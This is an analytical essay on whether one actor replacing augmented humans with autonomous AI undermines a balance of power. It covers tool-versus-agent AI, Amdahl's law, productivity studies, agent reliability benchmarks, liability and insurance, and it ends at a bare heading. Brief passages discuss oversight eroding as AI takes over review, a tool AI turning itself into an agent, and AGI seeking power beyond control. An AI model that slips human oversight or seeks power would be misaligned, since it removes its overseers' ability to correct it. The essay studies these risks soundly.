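# Whether one actor replacing augmented humans with autonomous AI breaks a balanced augmentation world

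## The balanced augmentation world and the argument that one defector breaks it

A balanced augmentation world is a hypothetical one in which many firms, governments and other groups have comparable artificial intelligence (AI) tools, all keep people in their decisions, and none can dominate the rest. Its supporters care about how power is distributed as well as about jobs and safety. If AI strengthens many human decision-makers without replacing any, power should stay roughly as spread out as it was before. The usual objection is that such a world lasts only while every actor keeps people in its decisions. An actor that let its AI act without waiting for people would gain speed and scale, and the others would have to do the same or lose.

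Suppose four freight companies use similar AI systems to price jobs and assign lorries. In each company, the system drafts a quote and a dispatcher accepts, changes or rejects it. Three neighbouring states use similar systems to read radar, and in each state an officer decides whether to fire. The companies compete and the states distrust one another, but all seven work at the pace of the people who approve the decisions. Then one company lets its system send quotes and book lorries by itself, all night, in every town at once. The dispute is over whether the other three companies can keep their dispatchers, and whether the states would face the same choice if one of them let its system fire without an officer's approval.

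### Human in, on and out of the loop

Augmentation means using AI to make a person more capable while the person still makes or approves the decisions. Autonomous AI chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Engineers and military planners usually describe the possible arrangements by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A car that can change lanes illustrates all of them:

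- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve an action before it happens. The car's display proposes a lane change, and the car stays where it is until the driver presses the indicator.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The car changes lanes when its software finds a gap, and the driver can take the wheel.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to intervene in time. A driverless taxi changes lanes while the passenger sits in the back with no controls.

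Only the car that waits for the driver's approval counts as augmentation in the strict sense. The supervised car and the driverless taxi are both autonomous.

The words "in time" matter because a supervisor can be too slow to help. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 30 metres a second, so a supervising driver who needs three seconds to look up and take the wheel will travel about 90 metres first. If the danger is 50 metres ahead, that driver is out of the loop, even if the manufacturer says otherwise. A driver who presses the indicator every time the display lights up, without ever checking the mirror, is formally in the loop but adds nothing. Whether an actor has kept its people in the loop therefore depends on what those people have time to do and are in the habit of doing, which is harder for an outsider to observe than an approval button.

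### Who defends versions of it

The best-known early version is "tool AI". Karnofsky (2012) proposed it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work). He had discussed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well.

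His model is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. He argued that most modern software calculates and acts in separate steps, so programmers can leave out the instruction to act. He was open to loosening this restriction in places. For example, the makers of a tool might let it collect data with less human review once particular steps had proved reliable. This would be a small, deliberate move toward the reduced human oversight that critics expect on a large scale.

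Autor and Manyika (2025), an MIT economist and a senior Google executive, make a related case about the workplace in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. They distinguish automation tools, which work without oversight and make the user's skill unnecessary, from collaboration tools, which multiply a skill the user has to bring. Dishwashers and automatic gearboxes are automation tools, while chain saws and stethoscopes are collaboration tools. A cockpit may contain both. An autopilot flies the plane while the pilot's skill fades, whereas a heads-up display puts speed, pitch and direction in the line of sight of a pilot who is still flying. Autor and Manyika report that airlines see fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane, but they give no figures.

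They also limit their case for collaboration to areas where full automation does not yet work and human expertise is still needed. It would be ridiculous, they write, to collaborate with a car's transmission. In August 2025 they thought AI would probably not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. Their defence of human involvement weakens in any area where AI is ready sooner.

Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argues against the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would race to a lead in powerful AI and use that lead to win over other countries. He proposes instead that the United States and China each adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. Developers would not build AGI until they could show how to control it, and both countries would prosper on tool AI in the meantime. The two governments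 would then jointly press the rest of the world to adopt similar standards, which is hard to reconcile with a world in which nobody dominates.

Aguirre (2025) probably gives the fullest version in *Keep the Future Human*. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would permit most systems that don't combine all three. He wants people to make the key decisions, and he wants the makers of any system that acts by itself to guarantee limits on what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability and a reason to believe it. He thinks power could still concentrate after governments had closed off AGI, and he doubts that freely downloadable models would do much to prevent this. He suggests public and non-profit developers, wider ownership of AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. On this view, keeping people in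 their jobs isn't enough to produce balance, because somebody also has to build and pay for the comparable tools.

By 2026 people were campaigning for this position. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles, on the grounds that it would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines".

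These writers would disagree about self-driving cars. Karnofsky's tool plans the route and leaves the driving to a person. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, and he counts autonomous driving and today's military AI as examples. Aguirre would presumably accept a self-driving car if it were narrow enough and came with guarantees. A company that runs driverless taxis has therefore defected by Karnofsky's definition but not by Tegmark's. The objection is clearest against the strict version, in which a person makes or approves each decision. Here, "defection" will mean a deliberate decision by one actor to remove humans where others have kept them.

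### The objection and its four premises

By 2012, Karnofsky had already heard the objection that somebody would build an agent to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He did not dispute that this would be tempting, but wrote that the fitting response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In doing so, he conceded much of the argument and made the outcome depend on enforcement.

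The best-known wording comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* called the use of tool AIs "an even more highly unstable equilibrium than previously argued". He meant that users of agents would outcompete users of tools, because agents would be both better at acting and more intelligent. The equilibrium is unstable like a ball resting on a hilltop, though in game theory a situation in which any one player gains by switching is not an equilibrium. Gwern adds that people's preferences differ, so some will inevitably choose agents, which is how the single defector enters the argument.

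But he claims less than his phrase suggests. He allows that legal rules, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and insists only that the pressure to adopt them will remain. The argument needs four premises to get from permanent pressure to the conclusion that one defector ends a balanced world, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

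| Premise | In the freight example | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removing humans gives an advantage. | The company without dispatchers quotes faster and more cheaply, even after it has paid for the system's mistakes. | What an actor gains by removing the human; Errors, liability and unreliability as reasons to keep people |
| 2. The advantage grows into power over others. | Extra profit buys more lorries and better software, until the company can dictate terms to customers and rivals. | Where removing people is decisive and where it is not |
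| 3. Rivals cannot answer it while keeping their humans. | Better tools, reputation or alliances do not save a company that still employs dispatchers. | Whether mutual restraint survives a single defector; Whether competing firms can keep their workers; Whether defenders must automate too |
| 4. Nothing enforceable stops the first mover. | No regulator, court, insurer or agreement can find the change and reverse it in time. | Past renunciations of useful technologies and whether they lasted; How the removal of humans could be detected; Which limits on autonomy exist and what would enforce them |

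All four premises assume that some actor decides to remove its people. The sections on how oversight erodes without a decision to end it, and on the military shift from approving to supervising, cover the possibility that no actor ever makes that decision.

Defenders of tool AI respond to different premises. Autor and Manyika deny the first for a large class of expert work, at least for now. Tegmark denies it for governments considering AGI. He calls their contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, so an informed government would not want to defect. But every government capable of racing has to believe him, because one that thinks it can control AGI sees an ordinary arms race with a prize at the end. Game theorists would ask whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other side does, or a stag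 hunt, in which restraint is better as long as the other side also shows restraint. Aguirre disputes the second premise by claiming that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it", and responds to the fourth by proposing legal liability and caps on the computing power that AI systems may use.

*Tools want to become agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, has a similar title but makes a different argument. Armstrong supposes that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal. The AI is one of the most useful resources its controller has, so for almost any goal the best plan may be one that turns the tool into an agent. This argument would apply even to a developer with no rivals, whereas the defector argument is about what rivals do to one another and would apply even if no tool AI ever produced such a plan.

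### Three meanings of "breaks"

People who say that one defector breaks the balanced world may mean that the defector harms others, that the others copy it, or that it comes to dominate them. Each of these claims needs different premises.

Harm requires the fewest premises. Only the fourth is essential, because the harm occurs when nobody prevents the deployment. An autonomous lorry can crash, and an autonomous air-defence battery can shoot down an airliner, even if removing the human gave its owner no advantage. The balance between actors may well survive such harm, and liability law and safety rules already deal with similar damage in other industries.

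Copying requires the first, third and fourth premises but not the second. In a trade with thin margins, a cost advantage of a few per cent may be enough to make the other three freight companies dismiss their dispatchers, though it would never let the first company rule them. Afterwards there are still four companies of similar strength, but the augmentation is gone, and so is whatever say the dispatchers had.

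Domination means that one actor gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals cannot recover or resist. It requires all four premises, including a stronger version of the third, that rivals cannot close the gap even by removing their own people. The easier it is to copy the defector, the less likely the defector is to end up in control, so anyone who predicts both copying and domination has to explain which actors copy in time and which do not. For instance, two rich states might keep pace with each other while poorer ones fall under their control.

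One actor could also dominate the others without defecting. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. An actor whose advisory system was far better than everyone else's might overpower them while a person approved every step. The balance therefore depends as much on actors having comparable systems as on the rule about keeping people.

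Aguirre would add that the defector may not end up in charge. He writes that an AGI race between the United States and China is a race to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". That claim depends on systems that surpass people in general ability and escape their control. It hardly applies to a program that books lorries overnight, though such a program could still put every dispatcher in the trade out of work.

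## What an actor gains by removing the human

A freight company that lets its system book lorries by itself gains an advantage only if its dispatchers were holding it back. They may have slowed each job, limited how many jobs the company could take on, or cost more than they were worth. Gwern explains the loss of speed with Amdahl's law, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl's 1967 account of how far extra resources can speed up a computer. Once every other step is fast, a process takes about as long as its slowest step.

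### Speed

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, human review takes a share h of it, and AI makes everything except the review k times faster. The review still takes h, and the rest now takes (1 − h)/k. The job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

This factor never exceeds 1/h, however large k becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so better software can at most double the program's speed.

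Without the review, the job takes only (1 − h)/k. Dividing the time with review by the time without it gives the gain from removing the person:

1 + kh/(1 − h)

The gain rises linearly with k. For example, a tender for a freight contract might need ten hours of work, including one hour of review by a manager.

| Speed-up of the other nine hours (k) | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
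|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 h | 9 h | 1.1 times faster |
| 2 | 5 h 30 min | 4 h 30 min | 1.2 times faster |
| 10 | 1 h 54 min | 54 min | 2.1 times faster |
| 50 | 1 h 11 min | 11 min | 6.6 times faster |

The manager is as fast in the bottom row as in the top one, but the company has a much stronger reason to drop the review. A promise to keep people in the loop therefore becomes harder to keep as AI improves, even if nobody's intentions change.

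Gwern adds that the gain may justify replacing people with an AI that is worse than they are in many respects. The table gives a rough idea of how much worse it could be. A company without review could throw away about 85 per cent of its tenders at k = 50, but only about 18 per cent at k = 2, and still finish as many good ones as a rival whose manager caught every mistake. Both figures assume that a bad tender does no harm beyond wasting the time spent on it, which is rarely true.

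The formula also assumes that the review takes as long as before. If AI tools let the manager check a tender in half an hour, the gain at k = 50 falls from 6.6 to 3.8. The gain falls further if the job contains other slow steps. If the company spends five of the ten hours waiting for the customer to answer questions, the job takes about six hours with the review and five without it, so dropping the review makes the job only 1.2 times faster, even at k = 50.

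Agents also have to wait for one another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with teams of AI agents that had fixed shares of a task. Larger teams finished sooner when the parts were independent, but gained almost nothing when each part depended on the one before. Even on the most divisible tasks, the speed-up stayed well below the limit that Amdahl's law sets. So removing the person doesn't let the owner make k as large as they like.

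### Scale and cost

Amdahl's law concerns the time that one job takes. A company with many jobs can keep its review step and finish as many tenders as it wants by hiring more reviewers, though each tender still takes an hour longer. Its output then grows only as fast as its staff. Reviewing a thousand tenders a day, at an hour each, would occupy 125 managers working eight-hour days, and recruiting and training them would take months. A company without review needs only enough computing power to run a thousand copies of the program, which it can rent for a day.

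Gustafson's law describes this use of extra capacity to do more work in the same time, rather than a fixed amount of work faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to people who work with AI. In its model, the share of a task that is new to the AI corresponds to h, because a person has to think it through. Extra agents can take on more routine work but can't speed up the new part. That would favour autonomy in booking lorries more than in designing a new kind of freight service. However, the paper's simulations show what follows from its assumptions and don't measure real teams.

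The cost gain follows the same arithmetic, with h as the reviewer's share of the bill. If a manager's one-hour review of a tender costs £40 and the computing costs the same, dropping the review halves the cost. If the computing later falls to £2, dropping the review cuts the cost from £42 to £2, or by about 95%. As with speed, the reviewer accounts for a larger share of the total as the AI improves.

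### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern's other argument is that agents have an advantage in intelligence. An agent can always act as a tool by only reporting its answer, so it performs as well as the tool where acting doesn't help and better where it does. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting.

He also argues that a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Statisticians do this when they end a trial early because the result is clear, or assign more patients to the treatment they are least sure about. They often learn more from the same number of patients than they would with a plan fixed in advance. An AI system can similarly choose which examples to train on, how long to work on a question and when to consult an outside database.

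Much of this agency is compatible with a human in the loop. A system can pick its own training examples and still leave every decision about a lorry or a missile to a person. Requiring approval matters most when the system learns by trying things in the world, because a person who has to approve each trial slows the learning down. The claim that an agent can always match a tool compares two machines, but the balanced world depends on how an agent alone compares with a tool and a competent person, who may know something that the agent doesn't.

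The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are likely to specialise. He accepts that people will build useful agents and doesn't insist on a human in every loop. But he argues that training a very large model to predict fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. A little further training can then make the model useful for a particular purpose. His example was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, for which he said the initial training took 99.9 per cent of the computing. That proportion is out of date, because developers have since used much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions.

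If Barak is right, an actor that sticks to tools need not fall behind in intelligence. But his account does little to weaken the economic argument, and in one respect strengthens it. If most of the intelligence sits in a model that anyone can use as an adviser, an actor that already has a good adviser needs only a thin extra layer to make it act, so defecting would be easy.

### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

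For the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimated what a whole economy might gain from autonomy between 2025 and 2045. In his "Tool World", AI only ever assists people. In his "Agent World", an AI agent can replace a worker entirely, and companies can create as many agents as their computers will support. The two economies start out identical and produce output Y as follows:

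- **Tool World:** Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)
- **Agent World:** Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. Capital's share of output, α, is fixed at 0.35. Agent World adds N agents, each worth ω average workers, with ω between 1 and 10. N is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a floor. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware can also make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware.

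Technology improves through research, which gets harder as the easier ideas run out. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 per cent. In Agent World, agents join the research workforce, and each is at least as productive as a human researcher. Most of these values are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing values at random from wide ranges.

Tool World grew by 2.0 per cent a year on average and Agent World by 5.8 per cent, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points, which compounds over 20 years to an economy about 1.7 times larger. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2 per cent of runs, when agents were scarce and not much better than people.

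Most of this gap follows from how Sytsma set up the two worlds, and he acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising. Tool World's workforce can grow only as fast as the human population, at 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year, while Agent World can manufacture workers. He also assumes that agents are safe and substitute perfectly for people, and that the transition causes no disruption. Because ω is never below 1, the model excludes cases where an agent does the job worse than the person it replaces.

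Tool World is also handicapped because its tools raise output only by helping researchers, so a dispatcher or an accountant with an AI assistant produces no more than one without. After 20 years its economy is only 3 per cent larger than an economy with no AI at all, which seems low for a world full of useful tools. Agent World also has more capable AI, since Sytsma intends it to represent AGI and Tool World narrower systems. Part of the 3.8 points therefore comes from better AI rather than from removing people.

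The model contains a single economy, with no trade or rivals. It compares a world in which everyone uses agents with one in which nobody does, so it can't show what one defector would gain over neighbours that kept their human workers. It does suggest that a defector would gain little by replacing a small share of its researchers. Growth barely improved in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and accelerated dramatically where they made up at least 90 per cent.

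Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's safety or stability would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its lower output until 2045. The exact figure depends on how much a planner dislikes risk, and he considers this a fairly low bar. A society might well decide that avoiding a catastrophe was worth that much, but a single company would compare its own profit with its own share of the risk and might decide differently.

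### Measured gains in software

People have handed AI more work in software than in any other field so far, and programmers leave detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

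Not all of that increase came from AI. When the team compared developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption below 20 per cent and did not clearly rule out zero. The team thinks these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limits on AI spending.

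Human review became the slow step, as Amdahl's law predicts. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

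Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality but would not reveal faults that take years to appear. AI increased output at this company, but monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, whereas the cost of AI per piece of work fell in the freight example.

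These figures can't isolate the gain from removing reviewers, because He and colleagues measured the combined effect of writing and reviewing with AI. People still looked at about two-thirds of the changes when output had doubled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 224 organisations that publish AI code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was only about 50 per cent before such agents came into use, so they were already less inclined to seek review.

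A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), comes closer to measuring the effect of autonomy. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured activity in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work with a programmer supervising brought the increase to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone until a task is finished brought it to about 180 per cent.

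The last step, from supervised to autonomous agents, raised developers' activity from 2.4 to 2.8 times its original level, a factor of only about 1.2. Most of the total gain was already possible with supervised agents. The autonomous agents usually still handed their finished work to a person for review, so the increase comes from removing the person during the task, not from removing the final review.

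Much less of the gain reached users. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and issued 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to human bottlenecks such as review. Each release may also contain more changes than before, so counting releases may understate the progress.

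Their explanation rests on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. They estimate it at 0.25. Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises output at the next stage by θ per cent, and that human effort at that stage stays fixed. Multiplying the code by k then multiplies the output by

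1 / ∛(θ/k³ + (1 − θ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the result would be 1/(θ/k + (1 − θ)), which is Amdahl's law with 1 − θ in place of h. An elasticity of 0.25 makes the bottleneck tighter. If θ is 0.9, unlimited code then multiplies output at the next stage by at most 2.2, compared with 10 under Amdahl's law.

Automating the earlier stages of a process brings a limited return while any later stage still needs people. This helps explain why large gains in coding have produced modest gains in finished software, and why a company might want to remove its last reviewer more than its first. But some limits, such as how quickly customers take up a product, lie outside the company and would remain after the last reviewer was gone. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in the total use of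 new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

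## Errors, liability and unreliability as reasons to keep people

A company that removes its last human reviewer no longer catches the mistakes that person caught. If the AI makes expensive mistakes, even an owner who cares only about profit may keep the reviewer. Removing people therefore gives an advantage only where the gains from speed and lower costs exceed the losses from extra mistakes.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

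Let q be the share of actions that the AI gets wrong, r the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error that gets through. Review costs c in wages and d in delay. Without a reviewer, the average action costs the company qL in losses. With one, it costs q(1 − r)L plus c + d. The company does better with the reviewer as long as

q × r × L > c + d

Suppose a freight company's system gets 1 per cent of bookings wrong, a dispatcher catches 60 per cent of the errors, and each missed error costs $10,000 in spoiled goods and penalties. Review then saves an average of $60 a booking. If it costs $25 in the dispatcher's time and $10 in delay, the company should keep the dispatcher. If a better system gets only 0.2 per cent of bookings wrong, review saves $12 a booking but still costs $35, so the company no longer has a financial reason to keep the dispatcher. Review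 costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.58 per cent.

This reason to keep people weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Delay may also become more expensive as the other steps speed up. A second AI system could replace the dispatcher even sooner. If it caught 80 per cent of the first system's errors, only 0.2 per cent of bookings would reach the dispatcher with mistakes, which would probably be the hardest ones to spot.

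Better tools can also help the reviewer. If they halved the cost of review to $17.50 and raised the dispatcher's catch rate to 90 per cent, review would be worth $18 at the lower error rate, slightly more than it costs. The company could also review only its most valuable loads. At the original review cost and catch rate, with 0.2 per cent errors, review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than about $29,000.

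### How reliable agents are

The most widely cited measure of q for long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours.

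Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Horizon | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) |
| 80% | 49 minutes (21 to 105) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

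For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could establish only a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called measurements above that level unreliable. It also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide intervals in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have human completion times that are only guesses.

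At METR's 80 per cent horizon, an agent still fails one task in five, while the dispatcher in the example keeps the job until the system is right about 99.4 per cent of the time. METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon, so its figures can't show when a company's system would reach that threshold. They suggest that in early 2026 agents were far below it on software tasks that take a person an hour.

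Agents seem to do worse in ordinary use than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own researchers. He estimated the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's benchmark was about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but his data come from companies that have an incentive to report good results.

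Reliability also differs by type of work. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Human reviewers will therefore probably stay valuable longest in work that depends on judgement.

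### The cost of a success on longer tasks

An actor could also accept a high failure rate and run the agent again until it succeeds. The cost of doing this rises steeply with the length of the task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further hour. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls as the task goes on, fits about equally well. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, both versions give the expected number of attempts at a task of length t as

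2^((t/T)^κ)

With κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and with a smaller κ it falls over time. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. An agent with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would need the following number of attempts:

| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 2 | 2 |
| 24 h | 4 | 3.1 |
| 40 h (one working week) | 10 | 5.0 |
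| 80 h (two working weeks) | 102 | 14 |

METR's figures fit a falling hazard better than a constant one. Under a constant hazard, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but it is about a sixth for Opus 4.5 and a tenth for Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals are too wide to be certain of either.

Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking a week's work takes eight hours, checking five attempts takes 40 hours, as long as a person would take to do the job. At $150 an hour for the person and $18 for computing per hour of work, the agent would cost about $9,600 ($3,600 for computing and $6,000 for checking), while a person working alone would cost $6,000.

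This arithmetic discourages companies from using agents for long tasks, but it doesn't always protect the jobs of the people who check the results. If an automatic test can recognise a good result, the company pays only the $3,600. The benefit of retrying also depends on being able to undo a failure, which is easy with a draft program but hard with a lorry full of fish sent to the wrong city.

The number of attempts falls quickly as horizons lengthen. If T doubles to 24 hours, the week-long task takes 2.7 attempts rather than 5, and the checking time falls from 40 hours to about 22. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks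 of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so earlier growth may be a poor guide to later growth.

### An error at machine speed

The inequality treats each error as a separate loss, but a fast system can repeat one error thousands of times before anyone stops it. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, when its system made over 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the update reactivated an obsolete function on that server.

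Nobody could have approved each trade at 1,500 trades a second. Knight's staff were watching, but they misread the problem and removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault. A second person would have been useful earlier, to check the technician's installation of the update. That check would have cost almost nothing compared with the loss, but the Commission noted that no second technician had done it.

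The inequality gives a reason to keep people at rare, high-stakes steps, such as installing an update, but little reason to keep them at the millions of small steps that follow. Exchanges and trading firms responded to losses like Knight's by adding automatic limits and kill switches, and kept the trading automated.

### Who bears the loss

Knight bore its loss because it was trading with its own money. A loss that falls on someone else affects a company's decision only if the law, an insurer or its customers make it pay. If the company bears a share b of each loss, its rule for keeping a reviewer becomes q × r × b × L > c + d. With the original 1 per cent error rate and b at one half, review is worth $30 to the freight company but costs $35, so the company dismisses the dispatcher. Review is still worth $60 to the company and its customers together, because the customers bear the other half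 of each loss.

An AI agent can't own money or owe damages, so liability falls on the company that uses it or the one that made it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A freight company that lets its system send quotes will usually have to honour them, even the bad ones.

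Liability for harm to strangers is less settled. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a claim for more than $110 million against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it and cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. In such cases the victim may have to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective. A small company can also cause more damage than it could pay for, and it has little reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

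Insurance can further weaken liability as a reason to keep people, because it passes the loss to the insurer. Many ordinary policies used to cover AI mistakes without mentioning AI, but National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that this is changing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Insurers worry most about one faulty model harming thousands of customers at once. According to AI Central, a broker told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company, but not many simultaneous claims.

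When an insurance policy excludes AI losses, the company bears them itself, which makes human review more valuable to it, provided it knows about the exclusion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that many companies don't. Exclusions also don't necessarily reward a company for keeping people. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would apply whether a dispatcher approves an AI's draft or the AI acts alone.

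Insurers that sell cover for AI set conditions, but these may not require a human reviewer. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the specialist insurer Armilla tests a client's models and examines its risk management before offering cover, and it refuses to cover medical diagnosis. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs and block bad actions. If such software worked well, an insurer might prefer it to a tired human reviewer.

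### The overseer who takes the blame

Liability can also lead a company to keep a person who does very little. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her account, a human operator with little real control takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

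In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone and also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

An employer usually still has to pay damages for an employee's mistakes, so the overseer mainly takes on criminal liability and public anger. That protection may be worth paying for even if r is close to zero, particularly if one person can sign off hundreds of bookings an hour. The company would then appear to practise augmentation, although its system was in effect autonomous. The same may happen if the law requires human oversight or if reviewers gradually stop checking.

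### The pauses of 2026

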